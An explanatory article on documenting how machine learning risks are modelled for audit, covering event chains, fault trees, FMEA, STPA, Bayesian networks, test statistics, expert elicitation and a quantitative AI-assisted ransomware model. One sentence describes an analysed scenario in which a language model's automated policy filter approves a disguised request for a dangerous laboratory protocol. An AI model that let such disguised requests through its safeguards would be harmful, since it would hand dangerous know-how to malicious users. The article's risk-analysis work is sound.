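# Recording how risk factors were modelled, and with what results, so that machine learning systems can be audited

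## What a risk factor, an audit and a risk record are

A machine learning system is a program whose behaviour comes from patterns in data instead of rules that a programmer wrote. Before a developer releases one, somebody usually estimates what could go wrong with it, how likely that is and how bad it would be. Risk recording means writing down how the developer made those estimates, what they showed and what the developer decided, in enough detail that someone who was not involved can check them later. An internal auditor, a regulator, a customer, an insurer or a court might do this checking.

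Suppose a company runs self-driving delivery vans in a city. Before launch, its engineers find that the software misses more pedestrians at dusk than at noon, and the company launches anyway. Two years later, a reviewer asks why the company judged this weakness acceptable. The company still has the test report, with the miss rates, and the signed launch approval, but no record links the test results to the decision. One engineer remembers a rule that the vans stop running at sunset, while another remembers a lower speed limit that made up for the misses. The person who estimated the risk has left, and nobody can now find out whether the decision was sensible.

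Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, argues that this kind of gap is common. Organisations usually keep the inputs to a decision and its outcome, but less often record which rule somebody applied, to what material and with what limits. The supporting evidence is thin and comes from another field. In 18 of 25 published notices in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content or accounts, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. Such gaps need not be deliberate. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, use the term "unwitting opacity" for cases where the people who build and run a system don't think to record how they did it.

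### Harm, hazard, risk and risk factor

Harm is injury or damage to people, property, rights or the environment. Engineers used to define it more narrowly. The 1999 edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51, which supplies vocabulary for international safety standards, used the phrase "physical injury". Electropedia's *harm* (2013), an entry in the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, has the same wording. The 2014 edition, which IADC Lexicon's *Harm* reproduces, has just "injury". Neither edition mentions rights, and much of the damage people fear from machine learning consists of things like refused loans and unread job applications. Writers on AI have therefore used wider definitions. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) counts both negative events and negative social developments as harm.

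A hazard is a source of possible harm, and it exists whether or not anyone has been harmed yet. For the delivery company, the hazard is a van that fails to detect a pedestrian. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) gives the example of a language model, a system that generates text, whose output encodes bias that harms or favours particular groups.

Risk is the probability that a harm occurs, combined with its severity. A van that scrapes a parked car every week and a van that kills someone once in ten years pose very different risks, but their failure rates alone would not show the difference in severity. There is little dispute about this definition. Electropedia's entry for *risk* (2013) takes it from the 1999 guide, and nearly the same words appear in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for the most capable AI systems,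 and in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). Protective measures lower a risk but rarely remove it. The remainder is the residual risk, which someone has to accept or reject. The van company can no longer explain why it accepted its residual risk.

A risk factor is a condition in a system's data, design or use that raises the probability or severity of harm. Risk factors for the vans include poor light, a training set with few pictures taken after sunset, and a delivery schedule that peaks at five on winter afternoons. Bengio and colleagues give the example of poor cybersecurity, which makes it easier for malicious people to obtain and misuse an AI system. Unlike a hazard, a risk factor such as dusk does not hurt anyone by itself. In practice, people use these terms more loosely. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*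 uses the term "risk source" and notes that some other standards use "hazard" for essentially the same concept, so a reviewer comparing two companies' files should check what each one means before counting anything.

### Two meanings of "model" and of "risk factor"

The machine learning model is the trained system. In the van, it takes a camera image and returns "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". The risk model is the developer's account of how a risk factor leads to harm, with estimates of likelihood and severity. For example, image contrast falls at dusk, so the detector misses more people, and a van at normal speed cannot stop in the distance left. The developer then estimates how many people would be injured each year and how severely. A risk model may be a set of equations, a diagram or two paragraphs of prose. It can be wrong even when the machine learning model works exactly as tested,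 for instance because someone's guess at how many people walk on unlit streets was too low.

The phrase "risk factor" comes from medicine, where it has two meanings. William Kannel, a director of the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study of heart disease, coined it in 1961, according to *Atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease risk assessment*. He used it for measurements, such as high cholesterol and high blood pressure, that predicted later disease. Schooling and Jones (2018), in *Clarifying questions about “risk factors”*, object that the phrase now covers two things: a variable that helps to predict who will fall ill, and a cause whose removal would keep people well. For example, high-density lipoprotein cholesterol predicts heart disease, and researchers long assumed that such predictors were also targets for treatment. They concluded that it was not a cause only after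 more than 35 years of research and the failure of a new class of drugs.

Schooling and Jones recommend the word "predictor" for a variable that only predicts, and the distinction between predictors and risk factors matters even more in machine learning than in medicine. The inputs of a clinical or credit model are its predictors, while its risk factors are conditions in how people built it and how they use it. Calling one of these conditions a risk factor also implies that it causes greater danger, which a correlation in the test data does not establish.

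Both meanings appear in a well-known case about pneumonia. Researchers trained a model on hospital patients to predict who would die, and in the data patients with asthma died less often than others. In the usual account, given in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a neural network rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care and treated them aggressively. The researchers worried about what else the network might have picked up, so they chose a simpler model that people could read. Asthma was a predictor of survival in this case. The risk factor was the mismatch between the training data, which covered only people who had received hospital care, and the intended use of the predictions, which was to decide who could do without it.

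*Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* corrects the usual account of a 1997 model that predicted patients' survival. The data could show only how likely a patient was to survive with the usual inpatient care, and the model's prediction was right for that. The trouble came from using it to predict survival at home without that care. The researchers who built the model had openly stated their assumption that the two were similar for patients with a low chance of dying in hospital. Later readers appear to have missed this crucial assumption and blamed the wrong thing, so recording it did little good.

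### Audit and auditability

An audit is a systematic, independent, evidence-based check of a system or process against stated criteria, a definition close to the wording in *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025). The criteria distinguish an audit from a test. A reviewer who checks whether a company followed its own rule for accepting residual risk is auditing the company, whereas driving the company's van around at dusk to see what it misses is a test of the van.

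Whether an audit must be independent is more contentious. Bengio and colleagues count a formal review by an organisation's own staff as an audit. Verma and colleagues do too, but they report that outsiders do not find internal audits credible, partly because companies rarely share the results. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* argues that there is no settled understanding of what an "algorithmic audit" is, and that an inadequate one can obscure problems and make a badly designed system look acceptable.

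Auditors can sometimes work without the developer's help. Verma and colleagues cite the news organisation ProPublica's audit of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica's journalists compared the program's scores with defendants' later criminal records and reported bias against defendants of colour. Auditors working this way can uncover a harm, but they cannot establish whether the developer knew of the disparity before release or why anyone thought it acceptable.

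A system is auditable if it and its development have the properties that make an audit possible. Two of these properties come up constantly. Traceability is the ability to follow a claim back to the data, code, test or judgement behind it. Re-performance is the ability of a reviewer to repeat an analysis from the record and see whether the same result follows. Both take deliberate work. Verma and colleagues quote the accounting scholar Michael Power, who described auditing as "an active process of making things auditable".

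Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2020), in *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, reviewed 32 policy frameworks from 2016 to 2019 and marked all but one as mentioning auditability. This is weak evidence about practice, since such frameworks state high-level aims and leave out the technical means.

### How auditability differs from its neighbours

Terms in this area overlap considerably. In *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a German catalogue of checks for developers and auditors, Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) classify auditability as part of transparency. Verma and colleagues distinguish auditability from transparency, and a few hypothetical systems suggest that they are right to do so.

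A system is explainable if people can understand how it reaches its outputs, but an explainable system may still not be auditable. Suppose a lender scores applicants with a twelve-line table that gives points for things like income and years at the same address. Anyone can use the table to work out why the lender refused an applicant. But the lender has kept neither the data behind the points nor any test of how the table treats groups such as recent immigrants, and no one wrote down why the cut-off is 60. An auditor can therefore explain each refusal but can't check whether the lender had good reasons for designing the table this way.

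A system can be audited even if nobody can explain its outputs. For example, a hospital might use a large neural network to flag suspicious X-rays, though nobody can say what in an image triggers a flag. If the developer fixed the acceptable miss rate before testing, kept the test images, reported results by age group and type of scanner, and had a named doctor sign for the residual risk, an auditor can check all of this without examining the network's internals. Cobbe and colleagues make the same point about courts, where reviewers assessing whether a decision took the right information into account can examine how people chose the inputs and training data without understanding how the technical components work.

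The van company publishes its code, its training data and the finished detector. This is transparency, the availability of information about a system. Other engineers rerun the training and the tests and get the same miss rate at dusk, which is reproducibility. The reviewer still does not know why the company decided that this miss rate was good enough, because rerunning the training and the tests cannot recover the company's reasoning.

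Cobbe and colleagues' term "reviewability" is the closest in meaning to auditability. They mean record-keeping at every stage of an automated decision, from commissioning through model building and use to later investigation, so that someone can review a single decision as well as the whole process. They take the idea from English administrative law, under which courts mostly examine how an official reached a decision rather than whether it was right. If a council that scores housing applications keeps such records, a lawyer can use them to reconstruct how one family came to be refused, without an auditor or audit criteria. The van software does not decide anyone's entitlements, so it falls outside the scope Cobbe and colleagues set, though they consider the approach relevant to algorithmic systems in general. Verma and colleagues treat reviewability as part of auditability, which seems reasonable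 for risk records because both depend on somebody having written the reasoning down.

According to *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025), accountability comes after an audit has established that a system complies with the rules, and it determines who is liable for decisions based on the system's output.

### The risk record

A risk record is a written account of how a developer modelled a risk factor (the process) and what the developer found and decided (the results). It differs from a risk register, the list that many organisations keep of all their risks, with priorities, owners and planned measures. The van company's register might well contain the line "reduced detection at dusk, medium, accepted". The risk record is whatever would let a reader work out how the company arrived at "medium". A safety case is a structured argument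 that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and it uses risk records as evidence.

When a record was written matters nearly as much as what it contains. Brandes takes this point from American administrative law, where courts judge an agency on the reasons it gave when it acted and are suspicious of reasons it gives later. An account that the van company put together today might be accurate, but the reviewer would have no way to tell it from a rationalisation.

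Cobbe and colleagues warn that recording too much information, or the wrong kind, also makes systems opaque. They want records to be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to their likely readers.

### Where the practice comes from

The oldest model is the financial audit. Auditors of company accounts keep working papers, a file of what they checked, what evidence they saw and how they reached their opinion, so that a colleague can trace a total in the accounts back to individual transactions. Safety engineers developed a similar record called the hazard log, a running list of hazards with the causes of each, its estimated risk and the measures against it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes the routine around such documents, in which engineers identify hazards, assess and control the risks, set an acceptable level of risk, document the risks formally and place the result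 in a safety argument.

After banks came to depend on statistical models for lending and trading, they began to manage "model risk", their term for the danger that a model is wrong or that someone misuses it. Guidance that American supervisors issued in 2011 made documentation part of that work. The banks' practice of having a second team re-examine a model from its documentation is probably the closest precedent for what auditors now want from machine learning developers.

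Machine learning came late to documentation. Verma and colleagues report that practitioners have tended to regard it as slow, optional and unnecessary in a fast-moving industry. From 2018 researchers proposed standard documents, among them the model card, a short published description of a model's purpose, data and performance. In 2019 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and research and civil-society groups, presented a project to pool these efforts, and its organisers named external auditors among the intended readers. *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, in the INTOSAI Journal, explains that the audit offices of Norway, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published a joint white paper for public auditors in November 2020 because they had little guidance on the subject. The National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial intelligence models*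 summarises risk factors listed in the white paper, several of which concern people more than software. For example, developers may focus on a numerical score and neglect other requirements, and public bodies may take on a model from a contractor without understanding how to maintain it.

The early proposals put more emphasis on results than on methods. The Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document* collects questions from a 2018 proposal by Arnold and colleagues, including whether the supplier is aware of possible bias, ethical issues or other safety risks from using the service. A supplier can truthfully answer yes and list the risks without explaining how anyone estimated them.

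## How a risk factor is modelled

Developers model a risk factor in two steps. They build a scenario, which is a chain of events leading from a hazard to a harm, and then estimate how likely the chain is and how severe the harm would be. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) is a survey from SaferAI, a non-profit that develops risk management methods for AI. It argues that the two steps belong together. People who skip the scenario estimate whatever they happen to have data on, and nobody can weigh one protective measure against another without estimates. Most existing work on AI treats the steps separately. For example, developers often report a system's score on a test of some dangerous skill, but that score is only an input to a risk model and doesn't itself measure risk.

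The usual format for the result goes back to Kaplan and Garrick, who in 1981 described risk as a triplet: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. A full risk model is then a list of triplets. Multiplying likelihood by consequence in each triplet and adding up the products gives a single expected loss. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that an extreme harm with a tiny probability can then come out as a minimal risk. One death every year and a thousand deaths once in a thousand years have the same expected loss, though few people would treat them alike. If a developer records only the expected loss, a reviewer cannot tell the two apart.

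To illustrate most of the methods below, suppose a hospital takes 50,000 chest X-rays a year, 500 of which show an early tumour. Software flags suspicious images, and a radiologist then looks at every image, flagged or not.

### Event chains

The harm in this case is a death that earlier treatment would have prevented. Four things have to happen: the X-ray shows a tumour (probability 0.01), the software misses it (0.08), the radiologist misses it too (0.25), and the delay costs the patient's life (0.3). Multiplying these by the number of X-rays gives the expected deaths:

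50,000 × 0.01 × 0.08 × 0.25 × 0.3 = 3 deaths a year

An event tree is a diagram of the same steps, with a branch for success and a branch for failure at each one, so that every possible ending gets a probability.

The probabilities can be multiplied only if each one is conditional, meaning that it is the chance of that step given that all the earlier steps have happened. Suppose radiologists miss 10% of all tumours but 25% of those the software misses, which are often hard for people to see as well. The correct figure to use is 25%, which gives 3 deaths a year, whereas 10% would give only 1.2. The hospital measured the 25% before it bought the software. If radiologists now skim the images that the software hasn't flagged, they might miss half of the tumours it misses, which would raise the estimate to 6 deaths a year. Over-reliance by users therefore enters the risk model as a change in one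 conditional probability, which nobody can find by testing the software alone.

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, makes every probability in its chain conditional on the system as configured. This seems right, because the 0.08 applies to one version of the software with one threshold for flagging suspicious images, and is weak evidence about the next version.

Someone also has to decide what counts as the event. Gasiola and colleagues show that this choice alone can make the same system look safe or dangerous. The chance that a given X-ray leads to a death is 3 in 50,000, or 0.006%. The chance of at least one such death during the year is about 95%, if the cases are independent. A developer hoping for light regulation would have reason to choose the first figure. Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of selection "risk hacking" and propose requiring estimates under several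 interpretations. The chain also covers only deaths. It leaves out patients who have a needless biopsy after a false alarm, and a reader could not tell this from the figure of 3.

### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from the bad outcome and works backwards to its causes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Reactor Safety Study, which the American nuclear regulator published in 1975, as the first large-scale use of fault and event trees.

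The analyst joins causes with two kinds of gate. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. In the hospital, nobody notices a tumour if no warning reaches the radiologist AND the radiologist misses the tumour unaided. No warning arrives if the software misses the tumour OR the hospital's network loses the flag, which happens 2% of the time. For independent causes, the OR gate adds the probabilities and subtracts the overlap, so as not to count it twice:

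0.08 + 0.02 − (0.08 × 0.02) = 0.0984

The AND gate multiplies its input probabilities, 0.0984 and the radiologists' overall miss rate of 10%, so slightly under 1% of tumours go unnoticed.

That result is wrong, because the two kinds of miss are not independent. Radiologists miss 25% of the tumours that the software misses, so those cases alone contribute 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.02, twice the total from the tree. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume independence and that the assumption is rarely justified. They expect an AI system's abilities to rise together, so that a system good at one step of a cyberattack is probably good at others. The work of modelling the dependence properly grows quickly with the number of quantities, since five quantities have ten pairs that might be correlated and ten have 45.

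Fault trees are useful even without numbers. Analysts look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of causes that produce the bad outcome. The hospital's tree has two: either the software and the radiologist both miss the problem, or the flag is lost and the radiologist misses it. The radiologist is in both, which makes an inattentive radiologist a bigger worry than an unreliable network. But the method depends on people being able to list the failures in advance, since a cause they leave out adds nothing to the total, as if it were impossible. Jackson and colleagues consider this dependence a poor fit for general-purpose AI.

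### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis goes through a system part by part. For each part, a team asks how it could fail, why, and what would follow. In the common scoring version, the team then rates severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, where a high detection score means that the failure is hard to catch in time. The product of the three is the risk priority number. Here is how the hospital might enter five risk factors that are typical of machine learning, with made-up scores:

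| Risk factor | Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few children in the training data | Software misses a rare childhood tumour | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
| Label errors: old scars marked as tumours | Software flags harmless scars | 3 | 6 | 3 | 54 |
| New scanner after launch | Software misses more tumours than before | 8 | 5 | 4 | 160 |
| Same patients in training and test data | Miss rate in use is higher than in the test | 7 | 4 | 9 | 252 |
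| Radiologists rely on the flags | Nobody looks closely at unflagged images | 8 | 5 | 8 | 320 |

The top two rows both score 54, although in one a child may die and in the other a radiologist loses a minute. If the hospital acts only on scores above 100, it will act on neither. Multiplying the scores isn't justified because they are ranks, and a severity of 9 isn't three times a severity of 3. Nobody can tell from the 54 alone which row it came from.

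*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* uses a similar index, and its hazards include subpopulations that a dataset does not properly represent. Assessors recalculate the index after each set of protective measures and repeat the process until no undesirable risk remains. This is sensible, but it gives people who want to launch a reason to score leniently. If the hospital's limit were 150, changing one detection score from 4 to 3 would bring the new scanner under it. A reviewer would want to know whether the score changed because something in the hospital had changed or only because somebody had changed their opinion.

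### Systems-theoretic process analysis

People are sometimes harmed even though every part of a system worked. The hospital's software might send unflagged images to the back of the reading queue. If it misses a tumour in a busy month, the radiologist might not see the image for three weeks. The diagnosis was then late even though the software performed at its tested rate, the queue ran as designed, and the radiologist spotted the tumour at once. *R-BED* also allows for harm without technical failure, from intended behaviour or from misuse.

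The engineer Nancy Leveson developed systems-theoretic process analysis for such cases. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. They then draw the system as a set of control loops, each with a controller that gives instructions and receives feedback. For every instruction, they ask whether it would be unsafe if the controller failed to give it, gave it in the wrong circumstances, gave it too early or too late, or stopped it too soon. Finally, they work out how each unsafe instruction could come about. Touzet and colleagues apply the method to a language model whose automated policy filter approves a disguised request for a dangerous laboratory protocol, and whose human override comes too late.

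Over-reliance is easier to understand in a control loop than in a list of parts. The radiologist gets feedback on the software mostly when it flags something. If both of them miss a tumour, the radiologist may not find out for years, if ever, so the radiologist's trust in the software grows whether or not it is warranted.

The method involves no arithmetic. The analysts make their judgement calls when they draw the diagram, such as whether to include the manager who sets the number of X-rays per shift or the company that updates the software. A reviewer who receives a list of fourteen unsafe instructions cannot tell whether the analysts considered a fifteenth and rejected it or never thought of it.

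### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of things that can vary, with arrows for the dependences between them and a table of conditional probabilities for each. It can represent the common cause that the fault tree left out. Suppose a fifth of the hospital's images are blurred because they come from an old scanner:

| | Blurred images (20%) | Sharp images (80%) | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
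| Software misses the tumour | 24% | 4% | 8% |
| Radiologist misses the tumour | 40% | 2.5% | 10% |

The probability that both miss a tumour is (0.2 × 0.24 × 0.40) + (0.8 × 0.04 × 0.025) = 0.02. This equals the event chain's 0.08 × 0.25, and the network shows that the 0.25 arises because people and software struggle with the same blurred images.

The network can also be used to calculate the probability of a cause from its effect. If the software has missed a tumour, the probability that the image was blurred is 0.048 / 0.08, or 60%, which is a reason to replace the scanner before retraining the software. The risk can also be recalculated when conditions change after launch. If the hospital takes over a clinic with old equipment and half of all images are blurred, the chance of a double miss rises from 2% to nearly 5% and expected deaths rise from 3 a year to about 7, even though the software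 hasn't changed. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) suggests that existing rules on updates may need to cover expected changes in the environment where a system operates.

Touzet and colleagues call the graph a strong assumption that is difficult to validate fully. The network above has no arrow from the software to the radiologist, so it rules out over-reliance by assuming that a missing flag has no effect on how carefully the radiologist looks. Adding arrows takes more work, because a node with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 1,024 rows that somebody has to fill in. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, which makes them awkward when attackers and defenders keep reacting to each other. Even so, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes these networks for setting limits on the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks,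 since they can combine facts about the world with facts about the AI system.

### Estimates from tests

The best source for the numbers in a risk model is usually a test. Suppose the hospital tries the software on 500 X-rays with known tumours and it misses 40, or 8%. It misses 24 of the 100 blurred images and 16 of the 400 sharp ones, so the 8% rate holds only for a hospital with the same mix of blurred and sharp images. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) similarly explains that if a railway system detects people on the tracks with a sensitivity of 99.9999%, the figure refers to people in the expected operating environment.

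Each rate also needs a margin of error. A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95 out of 100 repeated samples. The interval is about 17% to 33% for the blurred images and about 2.5% to 6.4% for the sharp ones. If a developer copies the 24% rate for blurred images into the risk model without its interval, the estimate will look much more precise than it is.

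Gasiola and colleagues note that if the software misses nothing, a developer could read zero observed harms as zero probability and would then have a reason to collect as little data as possible. The rule of three removes that incentive. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1%. To support the railway figure of one miss in a million, a developer would need about three million trials without a failure.

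The rule gives high upper bounds for small groups, as it should. If the test included 12 children with tumours and the software found every tumour, the rule puts the upper bound on the miss rate at 25% (the exact figure is 22%). The statement "no misses in children" would be true but nearly worthless. Unrepresentative data most often enters a risk model this way, when nobody calculates the upper bound.

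These results assume that the trials are independent and that no data has leaked between training and test. Three hundred X-rays of thirty patients are not 300 independent trials. Independence fails completely when someone is attacking the system. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, in which an attacker who has failed a hundred times uses those failures to design the next attempt. Leakage, for example when X-rays of one patient end up in both the training and test data, makes the software look better than it will be on new patients. This error shifts the interval without widening it.

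Label errors can hide the most dangerous failures while barely changing the measured miss rate. Suppose the hospital takes its "known tumours" from a radiologist's reading instead of later biopsies. The radiologist overlooks 50 of 500 real tumours, and these enter the test as healthy patients. The software misses 10 of those 50, and the test counts all ten as correct. The measured miss rate drops from 40 out of 500, or 8%, to 30 out of 450, or 6.7%, which looks like a small error. But the test no longer counts any of the cases in which both the software and the radiologist missed the tumour, and these are the cases that kill patients in the event chain.

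### Structured expert judgement

For many risks no test exists, so developers ask experts for estimates. When this is done informally, the most confident expert's view tends to prevail, so risk analysts use protocols. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes SaferAI's own procedure, which uses a protocol called IDEA. Experts make estimates alone, discuss them as a group, and then revise them alone. An analyst combines the revised estimates. For each quantity, experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest.

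Murray and colleagues also ran a small test of the review process. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities that a cybersecurity expert was going to assess, along with the written reasons for those three. The expert objected to all three. They conclude that the process works as planned. One reviewer and three numbers are weak evidence for that, but the test is a good idea and easy enough for other developers to copy.

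How finely to divide the question is a judgement call. Narrow questions are easier to answer and show which step matters most. But experts who estimate narrow steps may each picture a different attack, so their combined estimate may not describe any possible attack. A broad question avoids this problem but leaves the expert's reasoning unrecorded.

How the answers are combined matters at least as much. SaferAI gives all its experts' answers equal weight. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), assessors who disagree compare their reasoning and then choose the highest reasonable estimate, to avoid understating the risk. Both policies are defensible, but a reader who compared results from the two without knowing about the difference could draw false conclusions about which system was more dangerous.

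### A ransomware model and its numbers

SaferAI has published one of the more detailed quantitative models so far. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated how much AI adds to each. One of the nine is ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal a firm's files and demand payment, aimed at small and medium-sized firms. They began with the yearly damage when attackers make little or no use of AI:

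10 groups × 200 attacks per group × 0.064 chance of success × $0.8 million per success = about $102 million a year

They also published their reasons for these figures. They had three estimates of how many attacks a group makes in a year. The number a ten-person gang could manage gave 150, records of successful attacks gave 350, and how often a gang would need a payout to stay motivated gave 400. They chose 200, giving most weight to the gang's capacity. With the other values, the total would have ranged from $77 million to $205 million. The choice is reasonable, but readers could not have inferred it from the $102 million total alone.

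To model attackers with AI, Murray and colleagues replaced the single numbers with probability distributions and drew 100,000 random samples, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. With the best AI of autumn 2025, the most likely damage was about $103 million a year, and 90% of the samples fell between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion. With AI that could do every task in the two benchmarks they used, the most likely damage was $196 million a year, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion.

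The $102 million is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution with a long tail of expensive outcomes. The two are not comparable, so the difference between them doesn't show that AI added a million dollars. Murray and colleagues compare means instead, and on that measure AI increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios.

In the other two, AI apparently reduced the risk. The paper gives two explanations. The estimators thought that AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers, and they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the mean, so part of the apparent reduction came from how the estimators expressed their uncertainty.

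Most of the estimates for the case with AI come from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different cybersecurity experts. For the ransomware scenario, SaferAI also collected estimates from nine of the 43 human experts it approached. They expected much larger increases than the language model did, in places more than ten times as large. So the choice of estimator can affect the results as much as anything in the risk model. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

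### The dispute over numbers

SaferAI still argues for putting numbers on such risks, partly because a numerical forecast can be shown to be wrong. Murray and colleagues' methodology paper argues that a forecast of "significantly" more damage is very hard to refute, whereas people can compare a forecast of ten times more damage with the following year's losses. With numbers, experts can also see exactly where they disagree, and regulators can set precise limits. American aviation rules, for example, require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* likewise argues for numerical limits despite the uncertainty, so that people can tell when a system is getting close to one.

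The objection to quantifying unprecedented harms is that the figures mislead. An insurer can check a model of flood risk against flood records, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the catastrophes in these AI risk models have not happened, so there are no records to check the models against. Some of the workshop's participants doubted that more detailed models were worth building on such thin data, since the detail can give a false sense of accuracy. The models also cover only some of the ways things could go wrong, so their totals may be lower bounds. Touzet and colleagues, who favour using numbers, warn of "quantitative bias", the habit of giving precise-looking figures more weight than the evidence justifies.

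Where historical data are scarce, Wisakanto and colleagues think assessors should choose among broad probability bands, for example one for each order of magnitude, rather than name an exact probability. Their scale has six levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and a separate set of likelihood levels that each cover a range of odds. To estimate likelihood, assessors split a scenario into parts. According to Touzet and colleagues' summary, assessors multiply the probability that an AI system has a capability by the probability that someone misuses it and the probability that the misuse causes harm. If these are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.01, the result is 0.0009, and an assessor would record the band around one in a thousand. Wisakanto and colleagues also require assessors to write down their assumptions and evidence for each scenario.

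Recording a probability as a band avoids false precision, but large changes can go unrecorded. If each band covers a factor of ten, a safety measure that cuts a probability from 9% to 2% may leave the record unchanged. Somebody also has to choose the boundaries, and an estimate near a boundary can fall on either side.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. SaferAI's 90% range for ransomware spans a factor of about 200, which is wider than two tenfold bands combined. Anyone who reports the whole range is therefore saying roughly what Wisakanto and colleagues would have said. Murray and Papadatos from SaferAI also wrote the workshop paper with Wisakanto and others, so people who build these models have endorsed most of the criticisms of them.

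The objection does hold when someone compares a bare total with a limit. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which a company sets a limit of 0.25 and considers its system acceptable for deployment because it scores 0.18. The paper also warns that such estimates are sensitive to biased data and to assumptions of independence. If the range around 0.18 reached 0.30, the system would no longer count as acceptable.

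How accurate a risk estimate needs to be depends on its use. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models can disagree widely about yearly damage and still rank the same protective measures in the same order. Such estimates are enough for deciding which measures to fund first. Approving a launch requires an upper bound on the risk, which a model that leaves out scenarios cannot provide.

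## What the record has to contain

No list of contents for a risk record has become standard, but a developer can assemble one from existing guidance, mostly from two works. Wisakanto and colleagues set out what assessors should write down about every risk scenario, a practice they call uncertainty tracing. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a University of York method for building a safety case alongside the machine learning component it covers. A field belongs on the list if a reviewer could not proceed without it. Seventeen fields seem to meet this test, nine about the process and eight about the results.

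In the earlier example of the hospital with tumour-detecting software, the risk factor is blurred images from an old scanner. The software misses 24% of the tumours on blurred images and 4% of those on sharp ones.

### The process

The record has to state which system and version it covers. Suppose tumour-detection software is tested in January and updated in March, and a patient whose tumour it missed dies in June. If the record gives only the product's name, a reviewer cannot tell whether the test covered the version that missed the tumour. Wisakanto and colleagues ask for the exact release, any later fine-tuning (further training) or compression, and the date assessors used it. They also ask which range of versions the assessment covers, from a single build to a whole product line with its future releases. Reviewers should be suspicious of an assessment that claims to cover future releases,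 since nobody has tested them.

A reviewer needs the scenario to judge which errors matter. Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less dangerous than misreading it as 70 mph. An accuracy figure counts each mistake as one error, so a reviewer who has only that figure can't tell how dangerous the errors are.

The record also has to define the risk factor and explain how to measure it. "Blurred" could mean that an image's sharpness score was below a certain value, or that a radiologist complained about the image. If nobody wrote down which, a reviewer cannot check whether blurred images still make up 20% of this month's files. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that hands control back to a human driver when the light drops below a defined level, which it can do only because someone defined "poor light" as something a sensor can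 measure.

The reviewer needs to know where the data came from and what people did to them afterwards. In the York method, developers keep a data generation log of their decisions about collecting, cleaning and adding to the data. The guidance gives the example of a model that predicts heart disease from records in which many blood pressure readings are missing. The developers fill the gaps with estimates calculated from each patient's age. This may be reasonable, but a reviewer who doesn't know about it will mistake the estimates for measurements. Reported rates of missing clinical data run from 30% to 80%.

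The record should include the method because different methods give different answers. The hospital's fault tree gave just under 1% as the share of tumours that nobody notices, while the event chain gave 2%. A reviewer who has two such estimates without the methods can't tell whether the system changed or only the calculation did. The record should also include the reason for choosing the method, because a team that has seen both answers may prefer the method that gives the smaller one. Hawkins and colleagues want the team to explain in a verification log why it ran each test, and in a model development log why it chose that type of model. The Partnership on AI's reference document similarly covers choices about building and evaluating a model, with extra specifications for high-risk uses.

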